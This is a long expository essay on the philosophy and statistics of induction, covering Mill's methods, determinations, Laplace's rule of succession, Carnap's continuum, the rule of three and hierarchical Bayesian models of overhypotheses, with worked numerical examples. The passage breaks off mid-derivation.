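People can sometimes derive a determination from a theory, as crystallographers eventually did from the arrangement of atoms. Otherwise they have to find it by induction, and the evidence can come from other classes, as Mill thought it did in his example of the chemist.

Russell, in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* (1986), describes a traveller who meets her first Italian. He speaks Italian, and she concludes that all Italians do. When she learns that he is called Giuseppe, she does not conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. She has one case in favour of each claim, but she also knows that people of other nations mostly share a language with their compatriots and have many different names. Russell requires such outside evidence because a rule supported only by this one Italian would add nothing to what she had observed.

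The determination can be useful without being perfect. Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, measures how close one comes to holding by how often two things that agree in F also agree in G. He mentions Switzerland, India and Canada as exceptions to the rule about languages. A traveller going to a country she knows nothing about should calculate the rate of agreement for each country she does know, then average the rates.

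Suppose she knows ten countries. In nine of them, any two people share a native language. In the tenth, which is far larger, only one pair in five does. The average over countries is 92%. If she pooled pairs of compatriots from all ten, and nine out of ten pairs came from the large country, she would get 28%. That figure is right for a randomly chosen pair of compatriots, but she wants to know about a new country, so 92% is the better guide, provided that the new country resembles the ones she knows.

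Sometimes one case is not enough to generalise from, but several are. A gem's type does not determine its colour, because diamonds come in several colours. Russell suggests a weaker rule, that if many stones of one type are all the same colour, then every stone of that type is. Diamonds do not count against this rule, because a large sample of them would seldom all be the same colour. He supports the rule with blue sapphires, red rubies and purple amethysts. These are poor examples, because jewellers use colour to decide which stones to call rubies or amethysts, and sapphires are not all blue. Before we count uniform classes as evidence, we should check that nobody sorted them by the property in question.

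Determinations are also too easy to find. A car's serial number determines its colour because no two cars have the same number, so it never lets us infer one car's colour from another's. And if a set of properties determines G, it still does after we add unnecessary ones. As Davies points out, a person's postcode and how nice their neighbours are together determine which state they live in, but only because the postcode does.

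He defines relevance separately to exclude the neighbours. A property F is *relevant* to G if some set of properties that includes F determines G, but no longer does so when we remove F. Each unnecessary property we include multiplies the number of cases we need. If two yes-or-no properties determine the result, there are four combinations, and one case of each is enough. Mistakenly including eight more such properties raises the number of combinations to 1,024.

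### Two cases that differ in one respect

The most direct way to show that a property is relevant is to change only that property. Mill, in *A System of Logic*, called this the *method of difference*. In his notation, circumstances A, B and C are followed by effects a, b and c, while B and C alone are followed only by b and c. These two instances, one with A and one without, were enough for him to conclude that A was the cause of a, or an indispensable part of the cause.

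Suppose someone cuts a fish in half, salts one half, and hangs both in the same shed. Only the unsalted half rots. If the halves differed in nothing else that affects rotting, the salt kept the other half from rotting. In Davies's terms, the properties the halves shared do not determine whether fish rots, because only one half rotted. Similarly, common salt crystallises as cubes without urea and as octahedra with it, so the substance alone does not determine the crystal's exact shape.

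The method requires two cases that differ in only one respect, but any two things differ in more than one. The halves of the fish hang from different hooks, and one is nearer the door. We ignore the hooks because we already believe they do not affect rotting, but we might worry about the door. So we need some knowledge of which differences matter before we can use the method to learn more. The experimenter has to be able to rule out every other difference between the halves, but does not need to know in advance what causes rotting.

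Mill contrasted this with the *method of agreement*, which looks for the one circumstance that cases of an effect have in common. Two such cases prove little, because the effect may have had a different cause in each. He imagined two very generous people whose upbringings were alike in only one respect. That respect need not explain their generosity, because people can become generous in many ways. The method becomes convincing only when the cases are numerous and vary in everything else. He wrote that extra cases that differ only in ways already known not to matter add no evidence, except as a check against mistakes in observation.

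He went too far in claiming that the number of cases matters only because an effect may have several causes. It also matters because of chance. If salt did nothing, and each half of a fish had an independent 50% chance of rotting, in one trial out of four only the unsalted half would rot, so a single pair is convincing only if unsalted fish left in that shed reliably rots.

A pair of cases also can't prove, by itself, that the same cause operates in other cases. Mill was careful to say that A was the cause "in this instance, at least". The experiment shows only that salt preserved this fish in this shed. To extend the result to other fish, we need a determination, for example that fish of the same composition stored in the same way keep equally well.

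One pair of cases can show that a property is relevant, but not that it is irrelevant. If the salted and unsalted halves of a fish both stay fresh in a freezer, salt may still matter under other conditions. To show that salt never matters, we would have to compare salted and unsalted fish under every combination of the other conditions.

### What knowledge of relevance saves

A result from learning theory gives a number of cases that is enough when they are drawn at random. Suppose a dealer picks cars at random from a large stock. She records ten yes-or-no properties of each car and whether it passes an inspection, and she wants a rule that predicts which of the remaining cars will pass. Assume that the ten properties determine whether a car passes.

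Let H be the set of rules that are still possible before she looks at any cars, and |H| the number of rules in it. She chooses any rule in H that fits every car she has seen. She is willing to accept a rule that is wrong about a share ε of the stock, and a probability δ that her rule turns out worse than that. It is enough for her to see m cars, where

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

and ln is the natural logarithm.

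A rule that is wrong about more than a share ε of the stock fits one random car with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m cars is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

Let ε be 0.1 and δ be 0.05, so that the dealer wants to be 95% sure of a rule that is right at least 90% of the time. Then ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. The number of cars depends on what she knows about relevance:

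| What she knows | Possible rules | ln\|H\| | Random cars that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule is possible | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 709.8 | 7,128 |
| Only two properties matter, but not which | 720 | 6.6 | 96 |
| Which two properties matter | 16 | 2.8 | 58 |

Ten yes-or-no properties have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A rule assigns "pass" or "fail" to each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Two properties have only four combinations, so each pair allows 2⁴ = 16 rules. There are 45 ways to choose two properties out of ten, so at most 45 × 16 = 720 rules depend on no more than two properties.

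Most of the reduction in the number of cars needed comes from knowing that only two properties matter. Finding out which two lowers that number only from 96 to 58. Even if the dealer had recorded a hundred properties instead of ten, 143 cars would be enough, as long as only two mattered.

These numbers are higher than they need to be. The 720 rules include duplicates, such as "every car passes", which appears once for each pair of properties. Only 472 of the rules are different, and 92 cars are enough for those. The formula also has to work however common or rare each combination is. If all 1,024 combinations were equally common, about 2,500 random cars would be enough instead of 7,128.

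A dealer who could choose her cars would need far fewer, because one car with each combination of properties would give her the exact rule. That takes 1,024 cars if any rule is possible, and four if she knows which two properties matter.

The guarantee holds only if the true rule is in H and the dealer applies her rule to the stock she sampled from. If a third property matters, or if identical cars sometimes get different results, the figures for two properties no longer apply. She would probably notice this with 96 cars, because no two-property rule would fit them all, but she might not with only a handful.

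Suppose she has only eight cars, and the inspector decides each result by tossing a coin. A given rule then has 1 chance in 256 of fitting all eight results. If she chose two properties in advance, she has 16 rules to test, and on average 0.06 of them will fit. If she searches all ten properties for a pair that explains the results, she has 472 rules, and on average nearly two will fit. With a hundred recorded properties, an average of about 194 will fit. When a rule is found by searching a few cases, a perfect fit is therefore very weak evidence that the properties in the rule matter, and recording more properties makes the evidence weaker.

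## Counting cases when all are treated as alike

Once someone knows which properties matter, they can collect and count cases that share those properties. A count is a fair summary only if every case has equal weight as evidence. If an egg buyer thinks that size, shell colour and place on the shelf have nothing to do with freshness, she can write down "19 fresh, 1 stale" and throw away the rest of her notes, including which egg was stale.

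### Exchangeability

Cases are *exchangeable* for someone if the probabilities she gives them don't depend on their order or identity. For example, she thinks "fresh, fresh, stale" is as probable as "stale, fresh, fresh", and the same holds for longer sequences.

Cases can be exchangeable without being independent. The buyer who thinks it equally likely that all the eggs in the warehouse are fresh or that half are gives a probability of 1/8 to a fresh egg followed by a stale one, and 1/8 to the reverse, so the eggs are exchangeable for her. But she is 75% confident that the first egg is fresh, and if it is, she becomes 83% confident that the next one is too. If she treated the eggs as independent, with a fixed chance of being fresh, opening one would never change what she expected of another.

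The English logician W. E. Johnson stated this assumption in 1924, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later proved what follows from it. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, explains the result with urns. Suppose the buyer will open ten eggs, which she treats as exchangeable. Imagine eleven urns of ten balls each, the first with no white balls, the second with one, and so on up to ten. Her probabilities will match those of someone who picks one of the urns by a lottery and then draws out all its balls at random. Two people who both treat the eggs as exchangeable can disagree only about the lottery, that is, about how probable each number of fresh eggs is.

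If the sequence could go on for ever, the proportion θ of *favourable* cases, those with the projected property, replaces the number of white balls. Anyone who treats the cases as exchangeable then reasons as if each had the same unknown chance θ of being favourable, with a prior over the possible values of θ. Unless that prior rules out values near the observed frequency, her probability that the next case is favourable approaches that frequency as she observes more cases.

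Zabell considers this a solution to Hume's problem, which seems too generous. De Finetti showed what someone must expect if she treats past and future cases as exchangeable, but Hume would ask why she treats them that way. Goodman's emeralds raise the same question. Someone who treats emeralds as exchangeable with respect to being green will expect green ones after 2030, and someone who treats them as exchangeable with respect to being grue will expect blue ones. The theorem applies to both. Zabell himself says that exchangeability is a precise version of what Goodman called projectibility, so the difficulty remains, though it is now much easier to state.

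### Laplace's rule of succession

To get a number out of this, we need a prior for θ. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all values of θ as equally likely. The probability that the first n cases are all favourable is then the average of θⁿ over all those values:

∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1).

By the same formula, the probability that the first n + 1 cases are all favourable is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next case is favourable, given that the first n were:

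(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Under Laplace's *rule of succession*, if k of n cases were favourable, the next is favourable with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). If all of 20 cases were favourable, this probability is 21/22, or about 95%.

The rule also holds when the supply of cases is finite. In *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1918) considered drawing counters from a bag without putting any back, and took every possible number of white counters to be equally likely. He reported the same fraction as Laplace, which does not depend on the size of the bag. Two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had found this in 1799. Zabell explains the agreement by exchangeability. Whether the supply is finite or infinite, every number of favourable cases among the first n is equally probable, and for exchangeable cases those probabilities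 determine all the others.

Laplace's example was the sunrise. He took history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. Many later writers ridiculed him for this, but Zabell points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates days and seasons. He meant the rule for a person who knows only that something has happened n times.

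### Broad's objection

The same division gives the probability that the next m cases are all favourable:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 20 favourable cases, the probability that the next 21 are all favourable is 1/2, and the probability that the next 100 are is 21/121, or about 17%. This probability falls towards zero as the number of further cases grows, so a generalisation about an unlimited number of cases has probability zero, however many favourable cases support it.

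Broad objected to basing induction on probability alone. If there are N crows in all and someone has seen n, all black, the probability that every crow is black is (n + 1)/(N + 1). Since N includes all past and future crows, he called this probability "vanishingly small". He concluded that we need some further premise about nature to justify our confidence in laws.

One response is to accept the result. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, wrote in 1838 that no finite experience gives any probability to the claim that the future will match the past for ever. Zabell calls this response "stonewalling", though it does little harm to someone who only wants to know about the next few cases. Broad agreed that enumeration could be useful for predicting those. But physicists believe that all electrons have the same charge, and a method that always gives such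 beliefs zero probability cannot explain why they are reasonable.

The better response is to question the prior. When Laplace spread his probability evenly over all values of θ, he gave none to the single value θ = 1. Zabell argues that this seemingly neutral choice amounts to being certain from the start that the law is false. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* likewise describes it as a denial, without evidence, that a general law is ever true. Someone who is already sure that there are exceptions will not change her mind just because she hasn't found one yet.

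### Giving the law its own prior

In papers published between 1919 and 1923, the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed that a general law should have its own prior probability. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane was apparently the first to turn this idea into a specific rule, in 1932, according to *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023).

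Let p be the prior probability of the law "all cases are favourable", and spread the remaining 1 − p evenly over the values of θ, as Laplace did. If the law is true, n favourable cases in a row had probability 1. If it is false, they had probability 1/(n + 1). Seeing them therefore multiplies the odds on the law by n + 1, and its posterior probability is

p(n + 1)/(1 + pn).

With p = 0.5, the probability that the law holds is 21/22 after 20 favourable cases. Laplace gave the same probability for the next case alone, but here it applies to every case, however many there are. The probability that the next 100 cases are all favourable is 96%, compared with 17% under Laplace's rule.

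The prior matters a great deal, however. With p = 0.01, the same 20 cases raise the law's probability only to about 0.18. Reaching 0.95 takes 18 favourable cases if the prior is 0.5, but 1,880 if it is 0.01.

How much each case raises the odds of the law also depends on the alternatives considered. When the egg buyer's only alternative to "all fresh" was "half fresh", each fresh egg doubled the odds. Here 20 fresh eggs multiply them by only 21, because the alternatives now include warehouses where 95% or 99% of the eggs are fresh, which would also often produce long runs of fresh eggs. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a version of the formula for alternatives that make exceptions rare. If we would expect nine cases in ten to be favourable even if the law were false, 20 favourable cases multiply the odds by only about three.

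A single genuine exception reduces a law's probability to zero, whatever the prior. Jeffreys (1931), in *Harold Jeffreys on Probability*, used Newton's law of gravitation as an example. It had fitted the motions of planets, satellites, comets and double stars very accurately. But Mercury's orbit did not quite fit, and astronomers eventually found too little matter near the Sun to explain the difference.

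A prior of 0.5 for a law is only a convention, but sometimes a better figure is available. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) describes Haldane's own example from breeding primulas. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in 11 cases out of 12. If they do, the "cross-over" rate between them is exactly 1/2. Otherwise it can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Haldane could therefore give the exact value 1/2 a prior of 11/12. He calculated that 160 cross-overs in a family of 400 seedlings would reduce the probability that the rate is exactly 1/2 to about 3%.

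Stating the law as "θ = 1" means only that exceptions have a long-run frequency of zero, which does not rule them out. For example, the share of whole numbers that are not prime approaches 1 as we count higher, yet there are infinitely many primes. The prior should therefore go to the stronger claim that there are no exceptions.

### Carnap's formula

Laplace's rule belongs to a larger family, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap published in 1952 as a "continuum of inductive methods". Johnson had already derived it in the 1920s. Suppose that each case can have one of three or more values, such as colours, and that someone treats the cases as exchangeable. Suppose also that the probability she gives to white for the next case depends only on how many cases she has seen and how many of them were white, and that she follows the same kind of rule for every other colour. Johnson proved that, unless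 she ignores the evidence altogether, her probability after k favourable cases out of n has to be

(αb + k)/(α + n).

Here b is the probability she gave to a favourable case before seeing any cases, and α is the *concentration parameter*, the number of observations that would carry as much weight as this prior expectation. (Carnap wrote it as λ.) The formula averages b and the observed frequency k/n, with weights α and n.

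If all n cases were favourable, the formula becomes (αb + n)/(α + n). To find how many cases will bring this up to some probability q, we require αb + n ≥ q(α + n). Collecting the terms in n gives n(1 − q) ≥ α(q − b), and so

n ≥ α(q − b)/(1 − q).

For someone who starts with b = 0.5, this gives:

| α | Probability for the next case after one favourable case | Cases needed for 95% | Cases needed for 99% |
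|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 75% | 9 | 49 |
| 2 | 67% | 18 | 98 |
| 10 | 55% | 90 | 490 |

The number of cases needed is proportional to α. Mill's chemist, who is satisfied with one sample, has an α close to zero. For the naturalist who gave equal weight to every pattern of swan colours, α is infinite and no number of cases makes any difference. The number needed also depends on the starting expectation. With α = 2, someone who already thinks a favourable case 90% likely needs two cases to reach 95%, while someone who thinks it 10% likely needs 34.

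The row with α = 2 is Laplace's rule. The row with α = 1 comes from Jeffreys' prior, which Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives as another view of what counts as uninformative. So two people who both try to assume nothing can differ by a factor of two in how many cases they need.

Whoever uses the formula has to choose α and justify the choice. They can estimate α from how uniform other classes of the same sort have turned out to be. Without such evidence, setting α = 0.1 only restates in numbers the belief that one case ought to be enough.

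Carnap's rules have the defect that Broad complained of, since every positive α gives an unlimited generalisation a probability of zero. In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka and other philosophers weakened Johnson's assumption so that a law could keep some probability until the first exception. The defect matters less in practice when α is small. With α = 0.1 and b = 0.5, one favourable case makes it 78% probable that the next hundred are all favourable. An exception is more likely than not only in a run of more than 600,000 cases.

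### The rule of three

Statisticians who do not want to choose a prior can ask how common exceptions could be without making the record surprising. If a share p of the target class are exceptions, the probability of drawing n cases at random without meeting one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*. After 20 cases without an exception, the rule gives a bound of 15% (the exact figure is 14%). Getting the exact bound below 1% takes 299 cases without an exception, since 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under.

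This is a *95% upper bound*, which means that people who calculate such bounds from random samples will set them too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the share of exceptions lies below the bound. Someone who starts from Laplace's even prior can make that stronger claim, and needs almost the same number of cases. After 298 cases without an exception, she can be 95% sure that fewer than 1% are exceptions.

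Because the rule uses no prior, background knowledge has no effect on the answer. After one sample, the bound is 95%, so under the rule up to 95% of all samples of Curie's radium chloride might have some other crystal system, which no chemist would take seriously. The bound is much more useful for quantities such as the failure rate of a new machine part, where nobody has good reason to expect every part to behave alike.

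### The "law of small numbers"

Even researchers with statistical training often trust small samples too much. In 1971, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people at two psychology conferences the following question, reproduced in *A Compendium of Common Heuristics, Misconceptions, and Biased Reasoning* (Husereau, Cousineau and colleagues, 2024). An experiment on 20 subjects has given a statistically significant result, with z = 2.23. What is the probability that a further ten subjects, analysed separately, will also give a significant result on a one-tailed test?

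"Belief in the Law of Small Numbers" reports a survey in which psychologists were told to suppose that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a significant result, with a z-score of 2.23. They were asked how likely a second experiment, on 10 subjects, was to be significant on a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%, but the correct one is about 48%. The z-score measures how many standard errors a result is from zero, and halving the number of subjects divides its expected value by √2. The best guess for the second experiment is therefore 1.58, and a one-tailed test requires 1.645. Even if the first experiment measured the effect perfectly, the second would fail slightly more often than not.

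Tversky and Kahneman called the belief that a small sample will closely resemble its population the *law of small numbers*, a play on the real law of large numbers, which is about large samples. They also asked people what average IQ to expect in a random sample of 50 children from a city where the average is 100, if the first child tested has an IQ of 150. The correct answer is 101, because the other 49 children should still average 100, but a surprising number of people said 100.

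People who expect every sample to look like its population would make both mistakes. If they don't know the population, they assume it looks like the sample, and if they do know it, they expect the rest of the sample to make up for an odd start. Husereau and colleagues instead see a contrast between the two mistakes, since people rely too heavily on the sample in the first and ignore the observation in the second.

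Trusting a small sample is reasonable when α is small, as it was for Curie. This did not apply to the conference-goers, because the question contained evidence that people varied a good deal. If each subject contributes one measurement of the effect, a z-score of 2.23 from 20 subjects means that the average effect was only half the standard deviation between subjects.

### Signs that cases are not exchangeable

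The order of the results can show that cases were wrongly treated as alike. Suppose the buyer tests the eggs along a shelf in order and finds ten fresh and ten stale. If the eggs are exchangeable, all 184,756 possible orders are equally probable. A *run* is an unbroken stretch of the same result. These orders have 11 runs on average, and fewer than 2% of them have six or fewer. If she finds ten fresh eggs followed by ten stale ones, there are only two runs, and the probability of that is 1 in 92,378. She should suspect that the shelf holds two different batches.

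Too many runs are also suspicious. If fresh and stale eggs alternate along the whole shelf, someone probably filled it from two crates in turn.

She can detect a gradual change, or *drift*, by comparing earlier cases with later ones. Suppose nine of the first ten eggs are fresh but only four of the last ten. If order made no difference, the first ten would include at least nine of the 13 fresh eggs only about 3% of the time. Four in ten is then probably a better guide to the next egg than the overall 13 in 20.

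Counting runs is better than judging them by eye. In a study that Husereau and colleagues also describe, Konold and colleagues showed 79 people four sequences of five coin tosses and asked which was least likely. All four were equally likely, but only 38% said so. Another 29% picked the one in which heads and tails alternated.

None of these checks works if every case was favourable, because 20 fresh eggs in a row can come in only one order. Someone who hopes to support a universal claim is in this position, so she has to examine how the cases were obtained instead. Mathematicians have checked Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for all even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. But these are the smallest even numbers, not a random selection, and a pattern that holds for small numbers can fail for larger ones. For example, n² + n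 + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but not for n = 40.

Broad listed several ways in which crows differ from counters in a bag. An observer may count the same crow twice, and a crow may change colour during its life. Observers can reach only some regions, and they cannot observe future crows. He compared our position to drawing from a bag that is much deeper than our arms can reach and has a rigid partition we cannot get past.

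He also worked out how much difference this could make. Suppose someone draws 49 counters from a bag of 100 and all are white. If she was equally likely to draw any counter, the probability that the whole bag is white is 50/101, or about 50%. If she could reach only 50 of the counters, Broad's formula gives at most 50/51 × 1/51, or about 2%. The figure is this low because he assumed that the counters she could reach are no evidence about the others. That is as extreme as assuming that the two halves of the bag are alike, and most real cases are somewhere in between.

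## Counting cases when they come from different groups

An egg buyer with several suppliers faces a milder version of the problem Broad raised with his partitioned bag. Eggs from one farm tend to be more alike than eggs from different farms, because the same hens lay them and the same van delivers them. After opening twenty eggs from one farm, she knows a good deal about that farm and less about the others. How much less depends on how alike eggs from the same farm usually are.

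### The island study

People take this kind of uniformity into account even without training in statistics. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked 46 students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island and coming across a new kind of bird, the shreeble, that was blue. The students estimated what percentage of the island's shreebles were blue. Other questions were about shreebles that nested in eucalyptus trees, men of the Barratos tribe who were obese or brown-skinned, and samples of a rare element, floridium, that burned with a green flame or conducted electricity. Some students read about one case of each, some about 3 and some about 20, and every case had the property in question.

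For floridium and for skin colour, the most common estimate was 100%, even after a single case. Estimates from one such case were higher than estimates from 20 blue shreebles, 20 nests or 20 obese men. Sample size hardly affected the estimates for floridium but had a large effect on those for obesity. The probability that chance alone would produce so big an effect was below 0.001. The estimates for blue shreebles also rose with sample size, but the evidence for that rise was weaker (p = 0.11).

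The students also explained their estimates. This table shows how many gave each type of reason, with their average estimate in brackets:

| Property | Members are alike | Members differ | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 (98%) | 8 (82%) | 7 (92%) |
| Floridium burns green | 31 (97%) | 6 (82%) | 9 (91%) |
| Barratos are brown | 31 (98%) | 8 (80%) | 7 (94%) |
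| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus | 8 (96%) | 19 (78%) | 19 (84%) |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 (95%) | 22 (75%) | 17 (83%) |
| Barratos are obese | 5 (79%) | 31 (53%) | 10 (62%) |

For every property, students who thought the members were alike gave higher estimates than those who thought they differed. Ten students complained that a sample was too small, nine of them about the shreebles or the obese men.

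The students may have chosen reasons to fit estimates they had already made, so the table does not prove that their beliefs about uniformity affected their estimates. A second experiment is better evidence of this. Nisbett and colleagues showed 115 University of Michigan students videos of a student making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. The viewers then estimated how many of 100 participants would choose the same. Half had first listed the most common majors, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university concerned, which drew their attention to how similar its students were. These viewers generalised more from the one student they saw.

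Listing common majors gave participants no new information about taste in music, so people's expectations of uniformity can change for bad reasons. In an earlier study with the same videos, Quattrone and Jones found that students at Princeton and Rutgers generalised more readily about the other university than about their own. They suggested that people see less of the variety in groups they do not belong to. The effect of uniformity is well established, and Heit (2000) lists homogeneity among the "touchstone results" about inferences from single cases.

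### Expected variability as an answer to Mill

Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough to generalise from when a great many are not. Nisbett and colleagues, citing *Variability and confirmation* (Thagard and Nisbett, 1982), think a large part of the answer is how much we expect that kind of thing to vary in that kind of property. We expect all samples of a chemical element to conduct electricity or none to, but colour may well vary within a species of animal.

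How many observations are enough depends on the property as well as the kind of thing observed. The students generalised about a tribe's skin colour from one man, but hesitated to generalise about obesity in the same tribe from twenty.

Mill came close to the idea of expected variability when he remarked that animals vary more in colour than in anatomy. Expected variability is more useful than his remark because we can measure it, for example with the concentration parameter α, which is small when we expect a class to be uniform. But we could be wrong to expect each tribe to be uniform in skin colour, and then one tribesman would be as poor a guide to the others' colour as to their weight, so we still need a way to estimate α from evidence.

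### Goodman's bags of marbles

Goodman imagined a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several of the bags and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white. She then draws one marble from a new bag, and it is black. She can reasonably conclude that every marble in that bag is black, though she has seen only one of them.

She relies on the belief that each bag in the stack contains marbles of only one colour. Goodman called a belief like this an *overhypothesis*. It doesn't specify the colour in any particular bag, but it limits the possibilities for the new bag to "all black", "all white" and so on, so she can tell which is true by drawing one marble. In the language of determinations, a marble's bag determines its colour.

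Goodman's bags are easy to reason about because he emptied them and found no exceptions. But usually we have seen only part of each group, and the groups are only roughly uniform. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) show how to learn an overhypothesis from evidence like that in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*.

### The model level by level

A *hierarchical Bayesian model* assigns probabilities to hypotheses at several levels, each of which sets the prior for the level below. With black and white marbles, the data are the numbers of each colour drawn from each bag. Above the data there are three levels:

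- Level 1 is the share of black marbles in each bag.
- Level 2 describes the stack. It consists of b, the average share of black marbles across bags, and α. If α is small, nearly every bag is almost all black or almost all white. If α is large, every bag contains roughly the average mixture.
- Level 3 is the prior for b and α. Kemp and colleagues treat all values of b as equally likely, and use a prior for α that has a mean of 1 and favours small values.

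If we knew b and α, and k of the n marbles drawn from a bag were black, the probability that the next marble from that bag is black would be (αb + k)/(α + n), which is Carnap's formula. Here the draws from other bags provide evidence about α.

Suppose that black and white are equally common in the stack as a whole, and α is either 0.1 or 1. Two marbles from the same bag match with probability (0.5α + 1)/(α + 1), which is about 95.5% if α is 0.1 and 75% if α is 1. Each bag that yields a matching pair multiplies the odds that α is 0.1 rather than 1 by 0.955/0.75, or about 1.27. Ten such bags multiply the odds by about 11, and 32 bags by about 2,200.

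A single marble from each bag provides no evidence about α, because it is black half the time whether α is large or small. Drawing many marbles from very few bags isn't much better. If someone draws 32 marbles from each of two bags, and each bag turns out uniform, the odds on α = 0.1 rise by a factor of only 17. That is 64 marbles, as many as in 32 pairs, but they come from only two bags.

Kemp and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided 64 marbles among different numbers of uniform bags. Two marbles from each of 32 bags gave the strongest evidence that bags in general are uniform. The best number per bag depends somewhat on the alternatives considered. If α = 1 is the only alternative to α = 0.1, four marbles from each of 16 bags multiply the odds in favour of 0.1 by about 3,900, more than two from each of 32 bags.

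### Applying the model to the tribes

Kemp and colleagues replaced the bags with tribes to imitate the island study. They gave the model 20 members from each of 20 tribes. Everyone was brown in ten tribes and white in the other ten, so the model assigned high probability to small values of α. Given one brown member of a new tribe, it predicted that 99% of that tribe was brown, so one member was almost as informative as 20.

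For comparison, a version of the model with α fixed at 1 and b at 0.5 could not use evidence from the other tribes. It predicted 75%, as Carnap's formula does for those values. The evidence from the 20 earlier tribes accounts for the difference between the two versions' predictions.

For obesity, the model learned from 20 tribes, five each with rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. It then needed to see many obese members of a new tribe before it predicted that most of the tribe was obese. A rough calculation shows why. In this model, tribes' rates have a variance of b(1 − b)/(α + 1), where b is the average rate. Here b is 0.25 and the variance is 0.0125, so α is about 14. With those values, Carnap's formula gives a probability of 30% that the next member is obese after one obese member, 38% after three and 69% after 20. Reaching 95% would take 196 obese members in a row.

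These results resemble the students' estimates, but Kemp and colleagues invented the 20 tribes, and nobody knows what the students had learned about real ones. The comparison shows that experience with tribes like the invented ones would be enough to produce judgements like the students'.

Better evidence that people learn overhypotheses comes from an experiment with toddlers by Smith and colleagues, which Kemp and colleagues also modelled. The experimenters taught 17-month-olds names for four invented categories, such as "zup", using two objects from each that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. Eight weeks later, the experimenters showed the children an object from a new category and asked them to choose another of the same kind from three objects. The children chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% of the time in a repeat of the experiment.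 Children of that age do not normally favour shape, so they had apparently learned from the eight objects that things with the same name tend to have the same shape.

The model reproduces this result, but it also predicts that the children would extend the lesson to new categories when the experimenters left out the names, and they did not. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the model may need to give language a special role, or that without names the children did not realise the paired objects belonged together.

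### What the top level assumes

One objection is that the hierarchical model only moves the assumption up a level. Carnap's formula requires choosing α, and the hierarchical model requires choosing a prior for α. We could add a fourth level to learn that prior, but that level would need a prior too.

Kemp and colleagues accept that any account of induction must start from some initial knowledge. They write that what matters is whether we can make do with assumptions "we are willing to make". In *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, Kemp (2008) draws a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorem.

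Moving the assumption up a level is still useful, because evidence from many groups can correct a poor prior for α. Someone who thinks α is either 0.1 or 1, and initially gives 0.1 only a 1% chance, will be 96% confident that it is 0.1 after seeing 32 matching pairs, whereas someone who fixes α at 1 will never change her mind about how uniform bags are.

The model can also learn that groups are uniform without learning what they will contain. *Hierarchical models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, gives an example with marbles of five possible colours. The data are six blue marbles from one bag, six green from another, six red from a third and one orange from a fourth. The model then strongly predicts that the next marble from the fourth bag will be orange, but it makes no strong prediction about the colour of a marble from an unsampled bag.

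The model can also help with the phrase "of that sort", which gave Mill trouble. A single value of α would poorly summarise how much colour varies within animal species, since elephants are nearly all one colour and dogs are not. Kemp and colleagues extended the model to sort groups into kinds, each with its own α. They trained it on two categories of solid object, whose members shared a shape, and two categories of non-solid substance, whose members shared a material. The extended model sorted the four categories into the correct kinds, then classified a new solid object by its shape and a new substance by its material.

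But the modellers decided which features to record, including solidity. If someone recorded grue as well as green, sampling more bags before 2030 would not help to decide between them. The model also assumes that the new bag comes from the same stack as the others. If it comes from a different factory, one marble may reveal very little about the rest.

Finally, the prior gives zero probability to α being exactly zero. The model can therefore become almost certain that bags are nearly uniform, but never that they are perfectly uniform. Broad's complaint about Laplace's rule thus also applies to what the model learns about bags in general. Giving perfect uniformity a prior probability of its own solves the problem here too.

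### Why repeated cases from one group add little

One researcher on the island study once spent ten days in London, where it drizzled only twice, and for a long time afterwards he believed that people exaggerated how much it rains in England. His ten days all came from one visit, and dry days tend to follow dry days, so they were weaker evidence than ten days picked at random from different years.

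We can calculate how many independent cases a grouped sample is equivalent to. Suppose the egg buyer wants to know what share of eggs is fresh across all the farms that might supply her. She opens N eggs, m from each of several farms picked at random, and scores each egg 1 if fresh and 0 if stale. Scores from different farms are independent. Let σ² be the variance of one score, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two eggs from the same farm, which is 0 if they are no more alike than eggs from different farms and 1 if all eggs from the same farm have the same score.

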